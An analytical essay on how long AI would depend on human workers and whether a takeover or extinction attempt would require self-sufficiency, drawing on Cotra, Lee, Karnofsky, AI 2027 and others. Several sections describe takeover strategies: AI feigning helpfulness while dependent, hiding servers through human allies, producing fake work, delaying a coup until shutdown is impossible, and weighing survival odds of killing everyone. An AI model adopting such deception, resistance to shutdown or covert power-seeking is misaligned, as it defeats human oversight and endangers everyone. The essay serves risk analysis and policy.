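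Hadshar and Davidson treat days or weeks as the fastest that robot populations could double, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Fruit flies are good evidence that small machines with simple brains could double that fast, but weak evidence about an economy that also has to produce cranes and chip factories.

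Binder estimates the speed of growth from government data on what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He finds that if AI and robots replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. This growth would require no new inventions beyond the AI itself, because today's economy grows slowly mainly for lack of workers, and an automated economy could manufacture its workers.

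Even so, Binder expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and then two years to double again. His calculation also begins with AI that can do all human intellectual work, and he assumes that such an AI could operate robots well enough to replace workers. Lee doubts this assumption. The American figures show how quickly machines could multiply once they can do every job, but not when they will be able to.

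An industrial explosion could also begin well before AI was self-sufficient. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

### How many people does AI still need?

Cotra suggests tracking how many people AI depends on, to mark progress toward full self-sufficiency. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether it could soon depend on just a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do.

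Lee thought people following an AI's instructions could run a society a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, though he hoped people would refuse. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings and fix whatever the machines can't, and these jobs are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be in Chile. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four workers, so even 10,000 sites with one post each would need about 40,000 workers.

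The number needed also depends on how much the industry grows. Suppose it takes the equivalent of 30 million full-time workers today, machines take over a share c of the work, and the industry grows to G times its present size. It then needs

30 million × G × (1 − c) people.

| Size of industry | Share automated | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| same as today | 90% | 3 million |
| 10 times today | 90% | 30 million |
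| 10 times today | 99% | 3 million |
| 10 times today | 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1% of today | 99% | 3,000 |

If industry grew to ten times its current size, machines would have to do 99.9997% of the work for 1,000 people to be enough to do the rest. Companies that automate to expand could therefore depend on people for a long time. But an AI keeping only a small part of its hardware running would need far fewer people, as the last row shows. It might need only a few thousand long before robots could run the whole economy.

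A few thousand people are much easier to control than millions. Cotra thinks that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could plausibly rely on those it had coerced or who had willingly joined it. This is also why she considers the weaker milestones more useful to governments than complete self-sufficiency.

Governments could try to keep the number high. In an earlier article, Lee pointed out that few if any robots could fix power lines or replace failing servers. A reader of Understanding AI responded that governments should consider banning robots that could. Binder doubts that such bans would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and any country that allowed one would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. A ban in the few countries that make advanced chips might delay one for a while, but only if those countries agreed on it.

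### What would change their minds

Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids manufacturers produce and how well general-purpose AI controls them. If control stagnated for the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants someone to map which jobs people still do across the whole AI supply chain, including at TSMC and in power stations, and to update the map as automation spreads.

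Lee would watch some of the same numbers, but he cares most about the cost of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. He calls humanoids a canary in the coal mine. If robotics advances quickly while companies buy few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role beside specialised machines. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon. Cotra puts less weight on whether robots are humanoid, because specialised robots could also take over much of the work.

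So far, the evidence on robot control favours Cotra, since the best systems improved severalfold between August and November 2026. Humanoid production is also growing fast enough for her forecast, although most buyers don't yet want the robots for useful work. Repair matters most to Lee, but manufacturers have published too little about it to settle the question.

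## Whether an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself

An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human workers would soon lose its electricity and repairs. That gives it a reason to keep enough people alive and working, so some people worry less about extinction, at least until AI can operate without human workers. But dependence doesn't give an AI a reason to obey people, and some catastrophes could happen whether or not the AI survived them.

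### The self-destruction argument

The AI Impacts essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* makes the argument in full. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead".

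If everyone died, nobody would supply AI with electricity, spare parts or new chips, and it would eventually stop running. An AI has to keep running to pursue long-term goals, so killing everyone before it could maintain itself without people would prevent it from pursuing them.

For this argument, whether the AI could recover matters more than how soon it would fail. A large grid would probably collapse within days, but many chips could last for decades, so an AI with a little electricity might have years to find a solution. One reader of the essay agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for some length of time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The reader also complained that the essay doesn't work through how the AI might solve the problem, and so leaves out obvious partial solutions.

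### Could the AI learn the work first?

AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might work out how to run power stations and chip factories by itself, but thinks it could not be confident of succeeding without practice. Robots with hands as good as ours would help a lot, but people already have such hands and still find many skills hard to learn. An AI that killed everyone first would be risking its survival on skills it had never tested.

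It would indeed be a gamble, but waiting is also risky if people might discover the AI's plans and switch it off. Suppose an AI has a chance p of surviving if it kills everyone now, and a chance q if it waits until it is self-sufficient. Suppose also that people have a chance r of stopping it in the meantime. Killing everyone now gives it the better chance of survival if

p > (1 − r) × q.

If p is 5% and q is 95%, r would have to exceed about 95%. If p is instead 30%, which might be reasonable for an AI that could scavenge chips and solar panels as Byrnes imagines, r would only have to exceed 68%. These numbers are invented, and an AI would have other options, such as hiding or bargaining. But they show that the self-destruction argument is weakest for an AI that expects people to shut it down soon.

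The AI could avoid the gamble by testing its skills while people were still around. AI Impacts replies that people would find such tests much easier to detect. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its aims, but a chip factory is difficult to hide. Asking an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself from nothing would also be obviously dangerous.

This reply assumes that people would be alarmed by what they saw, but they might be paying for it. A company that hires an AI to run a power station tests exactly the skills the AI would need to keep itself running without people, and Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its own production as soon as the technology allows. Everyone could watch the number of workers fall and see only lower costs, and the AI could finish learning before it had to do anything suspicious.

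Even an AI that intended to turn on people would have good reason to be helpful while it needed them, so years of excellent service during that period would be weak evidence about what it would do afterwards.

### Could it keep the workers?

Instead of replacing its workers, an AI could force or persuade them to keep working. AI Impacts says this would require the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold different beliefs. That looks much harder than winning over a small group the AI chose.

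An AI that relied on human workers would need most of them only to do their jobs, which is easier than getting them all to support its rule. A technician at a power station can keep working without knowing who controls the company, as long as the wages arrive. An AI that secretly controlled a few companies or officials could leave most workplaces as they were. It would have to persuade or coerce millions of people only if the takeover became public and they refused to work.

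People may also be used to taking instructions from AI by then. *The industrial explosion* describes a phase in which AI monitors workers through phone cameras and microphones and advises each one in real time. This phase will probably come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires only better intellectual abilities from AI. An AI managing a San Francisco shop has already decided to fire an employee, although people reviewed the decision.

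So the essay's answer shows that an AI could not easily run the world economy with an openly enslaved workforce, but not that the AI would have to give up power while it waited for robots.

### An AI that doesn't need to survive

An AI might not care about its own survival. AI Impacts agrees that its argument would not apply to an AI without long-term goals. But such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone, because the usual explanation for why an AI would do so is that people would keep it from resources it could use for a long time. AI Impacts also notes that some people kill others and then themselves, so the possibility still deserves attention.

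But a long-term goal doesn't always require an AI to last long. Suppose a developer tells an AI to minimise all future warming caused by people, and the AI takes this literally. If everyone died, people would cause no more warming, so the AI could shut down the next day without affecting its goal.

An AI could also destroy itself by mistake. In 2023, somebody instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it got little further than web searches and social media posts. A reader of the AI Impacts essay imagined a stronger successor playing the same role, which gains control of many computers and much of the power supply, does terrible damage, and later tries to contact a maintenance crew that no longer exists. That kind of mistake seems believable, given that an AI agent has already ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

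Killing everyone would be harder for such an AI than causing a disaster. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that his team tried to work out how an AI might do it. They concluded that it would need four things: the objective of killing everyone, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to continue without human support. They think the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

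The last requirement matters even for an AI with no interest in surviving. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed in order to reach the survivors. It wouldn't need to make new chips, but it would need power, working machines and a way to move around for months or years. Such an AI could therefore cause a disaster long before it became self-sufficient, but it would probably need to be quite robust to kill everyone.

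### Manufacturing before killing

Yudkowsky accepts the main premise of the self-destruction argument, even though his warning seems to contradict it directly. In a later online discussion, he wrote that a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. He imagines it redesigning algae, which are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves, to build enough computing hardware to replace what people maintain.

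Yudkowsky and AI Impacts therefore disagree mostly about how long this preparation would take and whether anyone would notice. If biological machines could be ready in weeks, people might get no warning. If the AI had to build robots, mines and chip factories, people would have years to notice, though they might not understand what it meant.

Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that ordinary robots would be enough to sustain an AI without people. The AI could first gain power in one country by ruling through human figureheads. It would then have robots build more robots there until it had an industry that could run without humans. Turchin identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and guesses that construction might take around a year.

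A year looks far too short, since TSMC's Arizona plant alone ran a year late even with experts from Taiwan. Turchin also says the robot industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be very hard to hide. His order of events is more convincing, since taking over a country comes before replacing its workers. He points out that an AI could rule the world without robots if it enslaved people instead of killing them.

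Nikola Jurkovic, an AI forecaster, likewise expects the point of no return to come well before any killing. He thinks an AI will probably take over after hundreds of thousands of robots with human-level abilities are working in factories, or after it has built microscopic machines. He suggests that an AI that killed everyone would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots.

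Manufacturers could be making humanoid robots in the numbers Jurkovic gives quite soon, but he means robots that can do what people do, and today's can't. If production kept doubling every six months from about 16,000 in 2025, manufacturers would make 64,000 in 2026 and 256,000 in 2027, for a total of 336,000 over the three years.

The essayist Gwern Branwen thought Jurkovic's original comment overstated how quickly an AI would fail without people, since the AI could plan a controlled shutdown, store energy and concentrate on keeping one good site running. Jurkovic largely agreed, but thought that in the AI's place, even with 10,000 existing robots, he would find it hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips.

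Another commenter expected better software to solve much of this problem. By the time an AI could kill everyone, AI research would probably be moving very fast, and a few more doublings in efficiency might come within weeks or months. Three doublings would let an eighth of the chips do the same work. At the pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year, it would take

ln(1/8) / ln(0.91) ≈ 22 years

for seven-eighths of the chips to fail. This is a good reason to think the AI would have time to prepare for making new chips. It doesn't help with a leaking pump, which the AI would still need a robot to mend.

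### Power without bodies

An AI might take control without having any robots. Holden Karnofsky argues this in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AI systems want to defeat humanity and asks how they could do it, even if each were only about as capable as a skilled remote worker.

His answer relies on how many copies of the AI could run. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so he estimates that the hardware used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money, do research and buy more hardware. They could also recruit human allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well later.

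A human ally could rent a building and servers in their own name. The AIs could then use the site as a headquarters, and nobody would know to shut it down because the authorities would see only that person's business. Karnofsky adds that copies running inside an AI company might instead produce convincing fake work while using the company's servers for their own purposes.

A headquarters that was safe from shutdown could still lose power, and its owners would have to buy electricity and call technicians. This wouldn't be a serious obstacle as long as the business looked ordinary. But if governments discovered the headquarters, they could cut off its electricity, unless the AIs had already gained enough political or military influence to prevent them.

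*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a similar path and gives dates. In the version where companies keep racing, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. By the end of 2027, it could plausibly launch an open coup, but it holds back because people could still shut it down and it values certainty more than speed. According to the scenario, that December was probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future.

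People keep doing physical work for some time after that. In 2028, Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct workers building new factories. Many of these workers are former office workers attracted by high pay. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month. Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lost control.

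These dates look too early for robot production. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Reaching that rate would take between nine and ten doublings, so even if production kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would not get there until about 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before publication. A delay in robot production would keep the people in the scenario employed for longer, but it would not save them, because they lose control before the robots exist.

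The Existential Risk Observatory drew the same distinction in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which disputed the RAND team's work. It objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it needed to kill everyone.

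The Dutch example doesn't fit perfectly, because Germany had an army that could occupy the country, while an AI without robots would need people to do its policing as well as its repairs. But winning control still requires much less than killing everyone, and an AI could rule while depending on people, as human rulers depend on farmers and soldiers.

### Which dangers have to wait

An AI that aims to survive would need to be self-sufficient before deliberately killing everyone, unless it was willing to risk its own survival. An AI that isn't self-sufficient could still take over and keep people working, be used by people to cause a catastrophe, or cause a disaster itself if it were indifferent to its own survival.

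Suppose superintelligence arrives in year S and self-sufficient AI arrives g years later. The table uses S = 2031, roughly when Cotra expects AI research to go better without people than with them. It compares g = 5, close to Cotra's view, with g = 40, close to Lee's.

| Danger | Earliest date | With a 5-year gap | With a 40-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that aims to survive kills everyone | S + g | 2036 | 2071 |
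| AI takes over and keeps people as workers | about S, or earlier | 2031 or earlier | 2031 or earlier |
| People use AI to cause a catastrophe | before S | already possible in principle | already possible in principle |
| An AI indifferent to its survival causes a disaster | before S | before 2031 | before 2031 |

With the long gap instead of the short one, only the danger in the first row comes later, by 35 years. If Jurkovic is right that a takeover needs many capable robots, the date in the second row would also move later, but only part of the way towards S + g. Karnofsky's argument, however, requires only AI that is about as capable as people, which could put that date before S.

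A long gap also means that more of the danger comes before self-sufficiency. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance each year of taking over while it still needs people. The chance that it does so within the gap is

1 − 0.99^g,

which is about 5% for a gap of 5 years and 33% for a gap of 40. The yearly risk would surely change over four decades, and people might learn to reduce it. But a government that planned to act once AI became self-sufficient could easily be too late.

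A self-sufficient AI might not kill everyone right away, or ever. Self-sufficiency would remove one reason for it to keep people alive without giving it a reason to kill them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives two possible reasons. An AI with goals unrelated to people could use the resources they need to survive, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. The second reason is weaker if the AI already has firm control, since it could stop people from building a rival without killing them.

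### How much leverage people would have

People could refuse to work for an AI that needed them, but they would have to know it had taken power, act together and accept the consequences. By then, AI might also be running hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so switching it off could hurt people long before it forced the AI to make concessions.

The number of workers that AI needs also makes them seem more powerful than they are. If AI depended on 30 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, fewer than one in 100 would have to cooperate, and if it depended on 3 million, fewer than one in 1,000 would. An AI with money and good arguments could probably find that many, as long as they had the right skills and lived in the right places.

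People with scarce skills, such as the operators who keep a grid balanced, would have the most leverage. A strike by a few thousand of them could have more effect than one by a million ordinary workers. But a small group is also easier to identify, bribe or threaten.

People's leverage also depends on how quickly a strike would take effect. A strike at the power stations could stop a data centre within days, while a strike at every chip factory would leave the AI with most of its existing chips for years. Yet making chips may be the hardest job to automate, and it could account for much of a long gap between superintelligence and self-sufficiency. A strike would pose little threat to an AI with a few reliable power stations and some repair robots, even if it was still decades away from making a chip. People could therefore lose most of their leverage well before AI could survive indefinitely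 without them.

This leverage could still affect an AI's choices while it lasts. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith observes that classic accounts of AI risk assume AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If it couldn't, its choices would involve much more complicated trade-offs. An AI that risked losing its power supply might do better by cooperating, especially if people offered it something it wanted.

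An agreement of that kind would be most valuable if it covered what happens after the AI stops needing people. Otherwise, the AI would have a reason to keep its side only until then.

### What governments could track

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control of AI. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI could acquire all of these abilities without being able to maintain its own hardware, so governments need to track them separately from progress in robotics and factory automation.

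*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also defines loss of control without mentioning self-sufficiency. Its definition covers cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The paper recommends that governments develop emergency plans for such cases. While AI still depends on people, those plans could use that dependence by listing which sites workers can disconnect by hand and having them practise doing so.

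Self-sufficiency is still worth tracking, because even an early takeover attempt would probably involve steps towards it. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient, then looking for signs that one is trying to do so. These might include a company with no obvious customers buying generators, spare chips, repair robots and land. The human allies Karnofsky describes could disguise who was behind the purchases, but a large data centre's electricity use would be harder to hide.

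The map of human jobs that Cotra and Lee discuss would be more useful if it listed electricity, repairs and chipmaking separately. A government might worry if a power station could run for a month with nobody on site, even if thousands of engineers still worked in chip factories. Regular trials without staff would measure this directly. But they would also give AI useful practice, the same problem AI Impacts identified with asking an AI to demonstrate that it can rebuild itself.

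### Would self-sufficient machines evolve away from people?

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that self-sufficient AI, which he calls fully autonomous AI, would eventually cause human extinction even if it started with good intentions. His argument is about evolution. To keep going, such a system must constantly replace its hardware and learn new code. The replacements will vary, and parts and code whose effects help them persist and spread will become more common, whether or not anybody intended those effects.

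Machines are also made of different materials from living things and can thrive in conditions that people can't. Ellen argues that, over time, the surviving variants would change the world to suit machines. A control system might remove the harmful ones, but only if it could predict how countless parts would interact with each other and their surroundings, which he considers impossible. The control system's own parts and code could also change, so it would need another controller, and so on.

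Critics have objected that computers can copy code almost perfectly and use spare copies to correct errors, so there may be very little variation for selection to act on. One reader also asked why a single superintelligence with no rivals would evolve at all. Ellen replied that even a single system contains a changing population of parts, which wear out at different times and need replacing.

Another objection came from a reader who accepted that selection would eventually favour AI that exists only to propagate itself, but suspected that the effect might still be too small to measure when the sun dies. Ellen answered that biological evolution took about 3.4 billion years to produce a species that could destroy itself everywhere on Earth, and that machines would evolve much faster. But he admitted that he could not calculate the rate.

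A standard formula from population genetics gives a rough idea. Suppose one part in a million has a variation that makes it spread slightly faster, with an advantage s in each round of replacement. The number of rounds before half of all parts have it is about

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s).

For an advantage of 1%, this is about 1,390 rounds. If the machines replace their hardware every five years, the change takes nearly 7,000 years, or about 690,000 years for an advantage of 0.01%. Code that could copy itself every hour would need only 58 days at an advantage of 1%, but error correction also works best on code. On these figures, if useful variants keep appearing, the change would come much sooner than the critic's "before the sun dies" suggests, but selection on hardware would still be far slower than the other dangers.

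Competition between groups of machines could work much faster, because it doesn't depend on copying errors. On Binder's figures, an automated economy that reinvested everything would double in about a year, while one that spent half its output on people would take 20 months. Suppose two such economies start out equal. After ten years, the first has doubled ten times and the second six times. The first is then

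2^10 / 2^6 = 16

times as large, and the economy that looks after people has shrunk from half of the total to about 6%.

Neither economy has to contain an AI that dislikes people. Ellen's argument is therefore most worrying in a world with several self-sufficient AI systems, or several countries that own them, and no agreement to limit how fast they grow. A single superintelligence with lasting control and a firm commitment to people's welfare could grow more slowly, since no rival would overtake it.
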